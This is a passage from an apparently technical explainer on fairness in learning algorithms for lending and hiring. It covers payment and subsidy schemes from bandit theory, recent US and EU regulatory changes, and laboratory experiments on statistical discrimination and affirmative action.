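If everyone on the list is close together, the lender accepts whoever the lottery draws, and the lottery is fair. If the lender refuses, someone on the list is far behind, and the principal starts a search. It first offers no payment and notes whom the lender picks. It then raises the payment by 2*x* for everyone the lender hasn't yet picked, and repeats this until the lender picks someone a second time.

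Suppose *x* has fallen to 0.02 and Ben's estimate has risen to 0.59, while Ana's is still 0.62 and Cal's is 0.30. With three people on the list, the offer is 0.24. Cal's estimate plus the offer is 0.54, which is less than Ana's 0.62, so when the principal draws Cal, the lender refuses and picks Ana. The search then goes as follows, assuming that the estimates barely change during it.

| Payments in the search (Ana, Ben, Cal) | Ana's value to the lender | Ben's | Cal's | Lender picks |
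|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.30 | Ana |
| 0, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.34 | Ben |
| 0, 0.04, 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.38 | Ben again |

The principal drops Cal and continues the lottery between Ana and Ben, with a payment of 0.16. The search has reproduced the chain of overlapping intervals without the principal seeing any estimates. This works because two intervals of ±*x* overlap when their centres are at most 2*x* apart, and raising the payment by 2*x* is just enough to make the lender pick anyone whose estimate is within 2*x* of that of the last person added.

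The unfairness occurs while Cal is still on the list. Whenever the principal draws him, his loan goes to Ana, so she gets two-thirds of the loans and Ben gets one-third, although he may be as good as she is. With *k* people on the list, the principal draws the one who is too far behind about once every *k* rounds, so it soon discovers the problem. The search is also unfair, because the lender's choices during it aren't random, but it lasts only about *k* rounds. Each search removes at least one person, so there are at most *k* searches.

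Kannan and colleagues show that the number of unfair rounds is at most of order *k*² ln(*k*/δ), which doesn't grow with *T*. For three people and a δ of 5%, that expression is about 37, not counting a constant factor that the bound omits. The payments shrink as *x* does, and their total is of order √(*k*³*T*), as it is with full information. The lender's regret is also of that order.

### When the applicants change every round

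In the contextual case, where each group sends a new applicant in every round, the principal can't see anyone's features. For three or more groups, Kannan and colleagues prove that every round may be either unfair or expensive, with an expected cost of

(*k* − 1)/*k* × (1 − η),

where η can be as small as one likes. For three groups, that is about 0.67 per round.

Suppose the principal draws one of three groups at random and offers the lender 0.50 to choose that group's applicant. The applicants from groups B and C are equally good, but the lender's past data on them differ slightly, so it values B's applicant at 0.300 and C's at 0.299. It values A's applicant at 0.800. If the principal draws group B, the payment brings B's applicant level with A's, and B's applicant gets the loan. If it draws group C, C's applicant falls short by 0.001 and A's gets the loan. B's applicant therefore has a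 one-third chance of the loan and C's has none, although they are equally good.

This resembles the problem with Ana, Ben and Cal, but the principal can no longer solve it by learning from unfair rounds. A refusal used to reveal something lasting about Cal, but now it mostly reveals something about applicants who have already left. Even if the principal knows how each group's features truly relate to returns and what the lender believes about that relationship, as the proof allows, it doesn't know who is applying today. For almost any payment below 1, some set of applicants would make that payment unfair.

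The fraction (*k* − 1)/*k* appears because the principal may be able to pay less for one group, the one whose features the lender weights most heavily. When it draws any other group, it has to offer nearly 1. A principal with a sublinear budget can afford this in only a small share of rounds, so on the worst sequence of applicants the number of unfair rounds grows in proportion to *T*.

The table compares the growth of these costs for *k* = 3, leaving out constants and logarithms.

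| What the principal sees | Arms | Unfair rounds | Order of cost | *T* = 10,000 | *T* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | People | None | √(*k*³*T*) | 520 | 5,200 |
| Choices only | People | About *k*² | √(*k*³*T*) | 520 | 5,200 |
| Choices only | People | None | *T* | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Choices only | Groups | None | (*k* − 1)*T*/*k* | 6,700 | 667,000 |

The table leaves out constants that matter a great deal. If three people are equally good and δ is 5%, the offers in the refusal scheme stay above 1 until about round 44,000. Before then, a principal that caps its offers at 1 spends exactly as much as it would on a permanent lottery. Over a million rounds it spends about 400,000, which is less than the lottery would cost but far more than 5,200. A more careful scheme could probably reduce the constants, since Kannan and colleagues were interested in how fast the cost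 grows.

### How much depends on the worst case

These lower bounds show that no payment scheme is both cheap and fair for every possible set of applicants. Fairness may cost less with ordinary applicants, because the examples behind the bounds require two people who are exactly equally good and a third who is better by a specific amount.

They also depend on a definition of fairness that does not allow for small differences. Suppose the definition let a lender favour someone whose true expected return was up to 0.10 lower than another person's. With three regular applicants and a δ of 5%, the principal could pay 1 per round to run the lottery for about 14,000 rounds, until every estimate was within 0.05 of the truth. It could then stop paying, because anyone the lender favoured after that would be at most 0.10 worse than the people it turned down. The total cost would be about 14,000 whether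 the platform lasted for a million rounds or a billion, and the principal would need only the selection counts to know when to stop.

This wouldn't work as well in the contextual case. The lender might have made 5,000 loans to a group without ever lending to anyone like today's applicant, and the payer couldn't tell that from the counts.

The contextual bound also holds for any sequence of applicants, including one that an opponent has designed to make the principal do badly. Kannan and colleagues leave open whether the principal could do better if applicants came from a fixed probability distribution. They note that their refusal scheme doesn't carry over directly even then.

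Later research on payers with limited information usually assumes that the payer wants a high return. *Incentivizing Exploration in Linear Bandits under Information Gap* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) considers short-sighted users who see features that the payer can't, and proves that both the payments and the regret can be sublinear. This is encouraging for the open question, but the method has no fairness requirement.

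*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* studies a chooser much like the 2017 lender. The chooser picks the arm with the highest sum of average return so far and payment, and keeps those averages private. The principal earns its own reward from each choice, and its regret is of order √*T*, or *T*^(2/3) if the chooser sometimes experiments. Over a million rounds, that is 1,000 or 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound for choosers who experiment was of order *T*^(11/12), or about 316,000 over the same number of rounds, even though those choosers otherwise picked as if they knew the true averages.

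Such a principal can freely make offers that the chooser may refuse, which a fair principal cannot. In *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, the chooser's rewards are fixed. If the payment needed for some arm is between 0 and 1, the principal can offer 0.5, then 0.25 if the chooser accepts or 0.75 if it refuses, and keep halving the range. Ten offers locate the payment to within 0.001. *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023) assumes that the principal can pay enough to overcome any difference between the arms, as a peaked offer does, but doesn't require it to pay that much in every round.

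When the chooser is still learning, the required payment keeps changing. The algorithm in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games* therefore returns to bad arms in some rounds to make later searches for that payment easier. A fair principal couldn't do the same in lending, because it would be knowingly sending loans to worse applicants.

### What an outside auditor can conclude

An auditor who has only selection counts can't tell whether a lender meets this definition of fairness. A lender who chooses Ana every time is fair if she is the best applicant but may be unfair if she isn't, and the counts are the same in both cases. Counts are enough only to check a constraint such as equal acceptance rates.

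The comparison between 120 and 3,900 also suggests that access to a lender's records can be worth more than a large budget. But Kannan and colleagues compare only two extremes. The theorems don't give the cost of fairness for the many auditors in between, such as those who see applicants' features but not who repaid, or who receive everything a year late.

### What regulators can see in the United States

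American lenders must keep much of what an auditor would want. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issues to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to keep each application, the recorded information they used to judge it and any written reasons for refusal (*§ 1002.12 Record retention*). They must usually keep these records for 25 months for consumers and 12 months for businesses, or longer if they know they are under investigation. For certain home loans, they must also collect information about applicants' race and other personal characteristics, according to a summary of the regulation on Lexaris.

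These records contain the features and choices in the contextual model. The retention rule doesn't list repayment histories, though lenders need those for their own purposes. It also lets a lender discard an application long before a five-year loan ends, so an auditor who arrives late may be unable to match outcomes to features.

The contextual model fits American lending awkwardly because it gives each group its own weights, and the Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. The groups would have to be something else, such as types of loan.

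Regulators have recently lost some of their power to act on what they see. Regulation B used to recognise claims of *disparate impact*, in which a policy that looks neutral is unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification. The CFPB concluded in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the Act doesn't authorise such claims, because its text contains no language about effects. The previous rule had relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows these claims. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped pursuing disparate impact claims.

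This matters for the lenders in the 2017 paper, who pass over good applicants because they lack experience with them. These lenders don't intend to discriminate, so a disparate impact claim would have been the natural way to challenge them.

The change may not last. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) announced a lawsuit against it on 29 October on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit. A separate CFPB rule narrows an earlier one on small-business lending (KPMG, *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

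Disparate-impact claims have a firmer basis in hiring, where the Supreme Court accepted them in 1971. But a 2025 executive order, which the CFPB cites, makes it federal policy to avoid disparate-impact liability as far as possible in every field.

### What regulators will see in Europe

The European Union's AI Act gives authorities broader access, though only to AI systems. It classes systems for hiring and for assessing credit as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, national authorities can demand full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data, as far as their work requires. They can see the source code only if they need it to check compliance and have exhausted tests based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. For banks, the authority is normally the existing financial supervisor.

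The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. It also lets companies that use high-risk systems, as well as those that build them, process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A bank could then check its own decisions for bias against an ethnic group.

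Training data can contain both features and outcomes, so an authority could come close to full information about what a system had learned before its release. But the right of access in Article 74 doesn't mention the loans or hires made after release, and a lender's estimates depend on those too. The Act also doesn't help when a host or small lender picks an applicant without using an AI system, as the users in Kannan and colleagues' main examples might.

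## When hiring subsidies can stop

The payments in Kannan and colleagues' schemes shrink as lenders learn, but they may never stop, because the platform can never prove that one of two equally good applicants is better. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) describes a hiring subsidy that can stop early. As in Kannan and colleagues' 2017 paper, the decision-makers are short-sighted and the people they judge don't respond to the decisions.

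### How one bad hire can shut out a group

In the model, firms take turns hiring one worker each. Each firm chooses from new candidates in a majority group and a minority group, and sees each candidate's characteristics, such as a test score. It learns a worker's skill only after hiring them, and shares the result with all later firms.

As in the 2017 paper's contextual case, firms estimate separately for each group how characteristics predict skill. To justify this, Komiyama and Noda cite research showing that letters of recommendation for women in academic medicine differ systematically from those for men. Their main theorems, however, assume that the two groups are exactly alike and that firms don't know this.

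Suppose a candidate's expected skill equals their test score in both groups. As in Komiyama and Noda's simulations, scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and luck moves a worker's actual performance up or down with a standard deviation of 2. The first minority hire scores 3 but performs at only 1. About one hire in six has luck that bad. The firms use ridge regression, which pulls estimates from small samples towards zero, so they value each point of a minority candidate's score at

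(3 × 1)/(3² + 1) = 0.3.

They have hired many majority workers and correctly value a majority candidate's points at about 1 each.

A minority candidate with a score of 6 who competes against ten majority candidates has about a 50% chance of being the best of the eleven. But firms estimate this candidate's skill at 1.8, so they would hire the candidate only if all ten rivals scored below 1.8, which happens about once in 400,000 rounds. As long as firms hire nobody from the minority, the estimate of 0.3 doesn't change.

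Komiyama and Noda call this *perpetual underestimation*, which they define as no firm hiring from a group again after a few initial hires that the model requires. As in Coate and Loury's model, employers shut people out without being prejudiced. Coate and Loury's employers had accurate beliefs, but these firms are wrong, and a few more hires would probably show it. No firm wants to make those hires, because it would bear the risk while later firms got most of the benefit. In a short version of the paper, Komiyama and Noda describe information about the minority as a public good that firms undersupply.

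The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) groups this model with others in which society gets stuck because it learns too little about a disfavoured group. It describes work by Li, Raymond and Bergman, who likewise argue that hiring algorithms can be fairer and more efficient if they sometimes try candidates from groups with a short track record.

### When varied applicants correct the mistake

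The minority's prospects are much better if each round has only one candidate from each group. Even if the estimate stayed at 0.3, firms would hire the minority candidate in about 16% of rounds, because the majority candidate is sometimes weak. Each of those hires adds data, so the estimate recovers.

Komiyama and Noda prove that with one candidate per group, identical groups and normally distributed characteristics, the firms' total regret over *N* rounds grows no faster than √*N*, ignoring logarithmic factors, even without a subsidy. But the bound depends heavily on how much candidates vary. It is inversely proportional to the chance that a candidate scores below zero, low enough to lose to someone from a group that firms consider almost worthless. That chance is 6.7% in the example. If the standard deviation of scores were 1 instead of 2, the chance would be 0.13% and the bound about fifty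 times as large.

Earlier papers had found that variety among applicants can replace deliberate experiments. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) studies a short-sighted chooser facing an opponent who picks each round's applicants to make it do badly. Small random changes then alter the applicants' features. These changes are enough to make the chooser's average regret shrink over time, and larger changes make it shrink faster. When each group has its own weights, the chooser also needs enough data on every group at the start. Komiyama and Noda calculate that the theorem would require over 1,000 initial hires in their setting, more than the full length of their main simulations.

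Bastani and Bayati (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that a short-sighted chooser with two options learns about as fast as possible under *covariate diversity*, which roughly means that the cases the chooser picks are still varied enough to learn from. They had in mind settings such as clinical trials, where experimenting on people may be unethical. Their algorithm starts by choosing short-sightedly and experiments only if the data suggest it needs to. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) goes further and shows that, with diverse enough data, short-sighted choice almost matches the best rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem.

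These results are about learning speed and don't guarantee fairness in each round. They also treat each option as a separate group, so no group can outnumber another.

### When the minority is outnumbered

Variety among candidates stops protecting the minority once there are enough majority candidates, because the best candidate in a large pool is nearly always good. Komiyama and Noda prove this for the case where candidates have a single characteristic and each round has one minority candidate and more than log₂ *N* majority candidates, where *N* is the number of rounds. With a million rounds, the result requires at least 20 majority candidates per round.

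The logarithm comes from the chance that every majority candidate in a round is below average. Half of all candidates are below average, so with 20 majority candidates this chance is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Over a million rounds, there is a 39% chance that every round has at least one above-average majority candidate. If that happens and firms badly underestimated the minority at the start, they never hire a minority candidate.

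In a longer run, the initial mistake must be worse to last, because an exceptional minority candidate is more likely to appear. The proven chance of permanent exclusion therefore falls as *N* grows, but only as fast as a power of log *N*. Expected regret grows in proportion to *N*, apart from logarithmic factors. In the example with 20 majority candidates and one minority candidate, the minority candidate is the best in about 48,000 of the million rounds, and an excluded group would lose all of those jobs.

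Komiyama and Noda also ran 4,000 simulations of 1,000 hiring rounds each, with two minority candidates in every round. Perpetual underestimation was rare when each round also had two majority candidates, and it became more common as they raised that number to 10, 30 and 100.

### Paying firms to take a chance

The first proposed subsidy uses an *upper confidence bound*, the highest skill a candidate could plausibly have given the data so far. The government pays the difference between this bound and the firms' estimate, so each firm hires the candidate with the highest bound.

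Suppose each point is worth 0.3 ± 0.9 for a minority candidate and 1 ± 0.04 for a majority candidate. The best candidate from each group scores 6.

| | Estimated skill | Upper confidence bound | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority candidate | 1.80 | 7.20 | 5.40 |
| Majority candidate | 6.00 | 6.24 | 0.24 |

The firm hires the minority candidate and collects 5.40. If this worker performs at 6, as their score predicts, the regression's estimate of the value of each score point for minority candidates rises from 0.30 to 0.85.

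A payment of 4.20 would have been enough, since that is the gap between the two estimates. Komiyama and Noda call this cheaper version a *cost-saving* subsidy. To use it, the government would have to know the characteristics of the candidates the firm rejected, which it seldom does. The larger subsidy depends only on the hired worker's characteristics and past hires from the same group.

As data accumulate, the bounds get closer to the estimates and the payments shrink. Komiyama and Noda prove that total regret and total payments are both of order √*N*, again ignoring logarithmic factors, however many majority candidates there are. But some gap always remains between the bound and the estimate, so the government would have to keep paying forever.

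### Why the subsidy can end

Their *hybrid* rule pays the same subsidy, but only while it exceeds

*a* × standard deviation of characteristics × size of the estimated weights.

With *a* = 1, this is one standard deviation of estimated skill within the candidate's group. The government therefore stops paying when its uncertainty about a candidate is no larger than the ordinary differences between candidates. By then an underestimated group will produce someone good enough to be hired without a subsidy, so firms will keep learning.

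In the example, the limit for the minority is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 at first. The subsidy of 5.40 is far above it, so the government pays. The majority's limit is 2, so the 0.24 subsidy for the majority candidate ends at once. If the value of a minority point is 0.9, give or take 0.2, after more hires, the subsidy for a score of 6 would be 1.2. This is below the new limit of 1.8, so the government would pay nothing. It might still pay for a score of 10, where the subsidy would be 2. The limit is lowest for the groups that firms value least, so the payments last longer where the mistake is largest.

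Komiyama and Noda prove that regret is still of order √*N* under this rule, and that the total subsidy grows no faster than a power of log *N*. Increasing *N* from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √*N* by 10 but log *N* by only 1.5.

The bound on regret contains the factor exp(*a*²/4), and the bound on the subsidy contains exp(3*a*²/4)/*a*². These factors are 1.06 and 4.8 when *a* = 0.5, and 1.28 and 2.1 when *a* = 1, so the larger *a* saves the government money but leads firms to make slightly worse hires. Above about *a* = 1.15, both factors rise with *a*, so the bounds give no reason to choose a higher value.

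The simulations used *a* = 1, with ten majority and two minority candidates per round. The hybrid rule needed a much smaller budget than the permanent subsidy and had slightly lower regret, probably because it didn't push firms to hire minority workers they had nothing more to learn from. Perpetual underestimation never occurred under the hybrid rule. Komiyama and Noda also ran a 10,000-round test using the cost-saving version of both subsidies. Spending under the hybrid rule levelled off after about 100 rounds, while spending under the permanent subsidy kept rising.

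A government could instead pay firms to hire a fixed number of people from each group at the start and then end the subsidy. In the simulations, it took at least 50 such hires to make perpetual underestimation uncommon, and even 20 cost more than the cost-saving hybrid subsidy. A subsidy with a fixed end date may also stop too soon. Komiyama and Noda cite a laboratory study in which the effects of affirmative action faded when it ended before people had changed their beliefs.

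### Why Kannan and colleagues' payments last longer

The 2017 scheme, in which the payer sees everything, has a stricter aim and assumes less about the applicants.

| | Kannan and colleagues, with groups | Komiyama and Noda's hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Nobody has a better chance than an equally good or better applicant, in any round | Small total regret |
| Applicants per round | One from each group | Any number from each of two groups |
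| Where applicants come from | Any sequence, even one an opponent designs | Random draws from one normal distribution |
| Link between features and returns | Can differ between groups | The same in both groups |
| What the payer must see | Every applicant's features | The hired worker's features and past hires |
| Order of total payment over *T* rounds | *d*√(*k*³*T*) | A power of log *T* |

When hiring subsidies can stop depends on their aim. Suppose the hybrid subsidy has ended, and firms value a minority point at 0.95 and a majority point at 1. If the best candidate from each group scores 6, the firm picks the majority candidate every time. Kannan and colleagues' definition forbids this, so their platform would still be paying for lotteries. Komiyama and Noda count no loss, because the firm gets an equally skilled worker. Any rule that favours the highest plausible return can break the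 2017 definition, and the permanent subsidy would also break it, even while helping the minority.

The subsidies can end because applicants arrive at random. If an adversary chose the applicants, it could ensure that no minority candidate ever looked quite good enough to hire, so firms would learn nothing more once the subsidies stopped.

The assumption that the groups are alike is harder to defend, and Komiyama and Noda call it unrealistic. The theorem about the hybrid rule depends on it, so if a test score predicted skill differently in the two groups, only the more expensive permanent subsidy would come with a guarantee. Fairness and efficiency could also conflict, since the most skilled candidate might then usually come from one group.

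### Requiring interviews instead

Governments may find it hard to pay firms for each hire, so Komiyama and Noda also study the *Rooney Rule*. The National Football League introduced this rule in 2003, requiring teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head coaching job. In their version, a firm interviews two finalists, learns more about each and hires one. Under the rule, one finalist must come from each group.

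Interviews alone don't prevent the trap. Without the rule, a minority candidate gets no interview if at least two majority candidates look better. The theorem requires slightly more majority candidates than before, 25 instead of 20 for a million rounds.

The rule gives an underestimated finalist a chance to surprise the firm. In the example of the two candidates who both score 6, the firm values the minority candidate at 1.8 and the other at 6. If the interview shifts the firm's view of each finalist with a standard deviation of 2, the minority finalist gets the job about 7% of the time, which is enough for data to build up. With a standard deviation of 1, this falls to 0.15%. Komiyama and Noda prove that the rule prevents perpetual underestimation, but their bound is useful only if interviews reveal a lot.

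The Rooney Rule also disadvantages some skilled majority candidates. With ten majority and two minority candidates, the second-best majority candidate has an average score of 5.0, and the better of the two minority candidates averages 4.1. The rule therefore often gives the second interview to a minority candidate when the second-best majority candidate scores higher. This continues after firms have learned everything there is to know about both groups, so regret grows in proportion to *N*. In the simulations, a permanent Rooney Rule led to more regret than no rule. Dropping it after the first 100 of 1,000 rounds gave lower regret and fairer hiring.

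The record in American football is discouraging. *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles* (Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues) reports that Black candidates had about a third of the interviews with NFL teams between 2015 and 2022 but got only 8 of 56 jobs. Prejudice could explain this gap, and so could interviews that seldom change anyone's mind. With seven hires a year, data would also accumulate slowly.

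Farajollahzadeh and colleagues offer another explanation, in which firms judge both groups accurately. The two groups are equal in size and overall quality, but records reveal more about one group and interviews reveal more about the other. Suppose the quality predicted from records has a standard deviation of 0.8 in the first group and 0.6 in the second. If a firm interviews the top tenth of each, the first group's interviewees have an average predicted quality 1.40 above the overall average, compared with 1.05 for the second group's. Equal numbers of interviews then lead to fewer hires from the second group, even though its interviews are more informative. A temporary rule wouldn't fix this, because firms have no mistaken beliefs to correct. If only the most attractive employer adopts the rule, the group it is meant to help can end up with fewer jobs across the market.

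### If underestimated workers stop investing

Komiyama and Noda add, without modeling it, that underestimation would discourage minority workers from investing, as in Coate and Loury's model, and so worsen both the inequality and the loss of skill.

Baek and Makhdoumi do combine the two in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, though with a different kind of learning. Their firm hires everyone whose expected skill is above a threshold, and it judges a group more accurately the more of its members it has hired recently. Old data become less useful, whereas Komiyama and Noda's firms can use data from every past hire indefinitely.

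In one of Baek and Makhdoumi's examples, before they add applicant effort to the model, the firm wants applicants at least one standard deviation above average in skill. With perfect information it would hire 16% of the group. If it hired more than about 4.2% of the group in the last round, the hiring rate settles at 6.7%. If the rate starts at 3.5%, it falls to 3.3%, 3.0%, 2.6% and eventually zero, because the firm becomes too unsure about everyone in the group to hire them.

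A subsidy would therefore have a lasting effect if it raised the hiring rate to 5% for a single round, but not if it kept the rate at 4% for twenty years. Baek and Makhdoumi prove that one round of equal acceptance rates is always enough if the other group has already settled at a positive rate and the disadvantaged group is capable of settling at one too. In Komiyama and Noda's model, by contrast, firms learn as much from a hundred hires spread over a hundred rounds as from a hundred hires made at once.

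Baek and Makhdoumi then let applicants raise their skill through costly effort, which the firm can see. If the cost is high enough, the same two outcomes remain. People in the group that the firm still hires make some effort, and effort in the other group falls towards zero. Two groups that began with equal ability then differ in skill because of an error in judging them. Neither paper establishes whether the hybrid subsidy could still end as early when applicants choose how much effort to make.

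## Do people respond as the models assume?

In nearly all of these models, the people being scored know their chances, compare each option's drawbacks and rewards, and pick the better one. Real people may misjudge their chances or be slow to notice that a rule has changed. Researchers have tested these assumptions in laboratories, in schools and with a phone app, but seldom with the exact fairness constraints in the theory.

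### A subsidy that worked while it lasted

In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) led 268 people at the University of California, Irvine, into a trap like Coate and Loury's, then tried to get them out by subsidising firms. Half the participants played firms and half played workers, 67 of them green and 67 purple. In each round, a computer paired firms and workers at random. The worker decided whether to invest in training while the firm, which could see only the worker's colour, decided whether to hire.

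The payoffs were in tokens worth one cent each:

| | Firm hires | Firm doesn't hire |
|---|---|---|
| Worker invests | Worker 1,600, firm 1,600 | Worker 800, firm 1,200 |
| Worker doesn't invest | Worker 1,400, firm 400 | Worker 1,200, firm 1,200 |

A worker who trains gains 200 tokens if hired and loses 400 if not, so training is worthwhile if the chance of being hired is at least two-thirds. A firm does best to hire if it thinks the chance that the worker has trained is at least two-thirds. So if workers expect to be hired and firms expect workers to train, both turn out to be right. They are also right if both expect the opposite, but then both earn less.

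For the first ten rounds, training cost purple workers 600 tokens and green workers 200, so it was not worthwhile for purple workers whatever firms did. From round 11, it cost everyone 200 tokens. Ten rounds later, firms began to receive a subsidy for every purple worker they hired, trained or not. Depending on the session, the subsidy was 200 tokens for ten rounds, 900 tokens for ten rounds, or 200 tokens for twenty rounds. All sessions ended with ten rounds without a subsidy.

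With 200 extra tokens, a firm should hire a purple worker if the chance of training is at least a half, and with 900 it should hire the worker however low it believes that chance to be.

| | Before the subsidy (green / purple) | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **200 tokens, 10 rounds** | | | |
| Firms hire | 89% / 52% | 73% / 70% | 72% / 42% |
| Workers invest | 86% / 50% | 76% / 65% | 80% / 48% |
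| **900 tokens, 10 rounds** | | | |
| Firms hire | 90% / 54% | 72% / 86% | 78% / 52% |
| Workers invest | 89% / 58% | 78% / 69% | 83% / 59% |
| **200 tokens, 20 rounds** | | | |
| Firms hire | 83% / 63% | 69% / 85% | 71% / 63% |
| Workers invest | 83% / 75% | 74% / 88% | 80% / 67% |

The "before" column covers rounds when the two colours already had equal costs, so the gaps there are left over from an earlier disadvantage. The trap was only partial, since firms still hired purple workers more than half the time, and just 8 of the 67 purple workers went all ten rounds without investing. The subsidies closed or reversed the hiring gap, but it came back when they ended.

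The hiring gap fell from 20 percentage points before the twenty-round subsidy to 8 afterwards, which Dianat and colleagues see as evidence of some lasting benefit. But the gap narrowed only because firms hired fewer green workers. Firms hired purple workers 63% of the time in both periods, and purple workers invested less after the subsidy than before. These sessions also had the mildest discrimination to begin with.

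### Why the discrimination came back

In every round, participants also reported how likely they thought it was that their partner would hire or had invested, and they had a financial incentive to be honest. Given those beliefs, 85% of their choices were the best available. The beliefs barely changed when the subsidy began. During the ten-round subsidies, firms were confident enough to hire a purple worker without the payment in only 42% of cases when the subsidy was 200 tokens and 47% when it was 900. During the twenty-round subsidy, the figure was 67%.

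Komiyama and Noda's hybrid subsidy stops once the data on a group are good enough. Their model assumes that firms believe the regression's estimates. The people who run real firms may hold on to an old opinion for longer than the data justify, so the subsidy could stop too early.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem, though. Before each decision, participants saw the average investment and hiring rates for each colour over all previous rounds, including the first ten, when purple workers had no reason to invest. By the end of the ten-round, 200-token subsidy, the displayed investment rate for purple workers would have been about 41%, although 65% had invested during the subsidy. Firms were more optimistic about purple workers than the displayed rate implied, but an employer who looked mainly at recent hires might have changed its mind sooner.

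Even so, the twenty-round result is hard to reconcile with the models of repeated rounds, in which employers set their rule using the last round's qualified share. While that subsidy ran, 88% of purple workers invested and firms hired 85% of them. Both rates are well above two-thirds, so investing and hiring should have continued without the subsidy. They may have fallen because purple workers expected firms to hire less once the subsidy ended and so invested less, which gave firms a good reason to hire less.

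The short-sighted lenders in the 2017 paper by Kannan and colleagues never learn about the people they reject, which is a different problem. In this experiment, discrimination persisted even though firms found out after every round whether their partner had invested, whether or not they had hired that partner.

The stakes were small, since participants received the payoff from one randomly chosen round and the good outcome paid $4 more than the bad one. A session lasted about an hour, whereas an employer's view of a group may form over decades.

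Evidence from real labour markets is mixed. Dianat and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Conrad Miller that found positive effects from temporary affirmative action, which Miller attributes to employers improving their hiring practices. The laboratory firms had no such practices to improve because they could see only a worker's colour. By contrast, a 2007 study by Myers suggests that minority employment in California dropped sharply relative to the rest of the country after the state banned affirmative action.

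### Do workers invest less under a quota?

The Irvine experiment gave firms no test of whether a worker was trained, so TPR and FPR were equal by design. Workers gained from training only because it made the job itself worth more. A policy that led firms to hire every purple worker would therefore have given those workers the strongest possible reason to train. This design rules out Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium, in which lower standards weaken the incentive to qualify.

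*Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) did test this, with participants playing the workers and a computer playing the firms. The experiment easily reproduced most features of the benign equilibrium, in which a quota eliminates the negative stereotype. It didn't reproduce the patronizing equilibrium, because workers invested more than the theory predicted. An earlier version, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007), attributes this to a *certainty effect*, the tendency to give extra weight to a guaranteed outcome. That fits the model, in which a quota can make the better job certain for anyone who qualifies.

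*Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota* (Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, 2013) reports the most detailed test. Ninety students at Deakin University in Melbourne played workers from the disadvantaged group, and a computer again played the employers. The students played ten rounds without a quota, fifteen with one and ten after its removal. The better job paid 150 points, 100 more than the basic job, and each student drew a new training cost between 0 and 100 points in every round. The instructions described the task as an "investment game" and never mentioned discrimination. Students saw the quota only as a change in the chance of getting the better job after each test result.

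The experiment had three versions. In the "benign" version, theory predicts that a quota raises investment permanently. In the "patronizing" version, it should raise investment a little, and only while the quota lasts. In the "worsening" version, it should reduce investment.

In the worsening version, a qualified worker gets the better job 40% of the time before the quota, and an unqualified worker never does. That 40-point difference is the incentive to invest, so 40% of workers should invest. The quota requires employers to accept the same share of this group as of the other group, which is 80% qualified. Every qualified worker then gets the job, but so do most of those who fail the test. If 20% of the group invests, an unqualified worker has an 80% chance of the job. The incentive is then 100 − 80 = 20 points, so 20% of workers should invest, which matches the assumed share.

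| Version | Before the quota (predicted / actual investment) | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 10% / 45% | 40% / 51% | 40% / 48% |
| Patronizing | 10% / 41% | 20% / 36% | 10% / 31% |
| Worsening | 40% / 59% | 20% / 46% | 40% / 48% |

Students invested too much in every condition. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that the students were too optimistic, wanted to please the experimenters, or tried harder simply because something had changed. Investment fell as the cost rose, but without the sharp cut-off that the investment rule predicts.

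Whether the quota discouraged investment depends on how one interprets the results of the worsening version. Average investment fell from 59% to 46%. In the last three rounds of each stage, once students had some experience, it went from 63% to 38% and back up to 50%, which looks much like the prediction. Investment was also lower under the quota in a simple regression. But investment tended to drift down over time, so Feltovich and colleagues prefer to compare investment under the quota with what it would have been if the earlier drift had continued. On that comparison, the quota had no significant effect in the worsening version. In the patronizing version, investment fell from 41% to 36%, but this was higher than it would have been if the drift had continued.

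That requires projecting a ten-round trend over fifteen more rounds, and thirty students per version is a small sample for doing so. Unlike the raw averages, the regressions adjust for the costs students happened to draw. Still, the raw figures for the worsening version show no decline before the quota, since investment in the last three rounds was above the average for that stage. The quota probably discouraged some students.

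Something like the predicted patronizing equilibrium also appeared, but it was milder. In the last three rounds of the quota, 27% of students in the patronizing version and 38% in the worsening version invested, compared with 80% of the computerised advantaged group, so an employer would still have thought less of the disadvantaged group.

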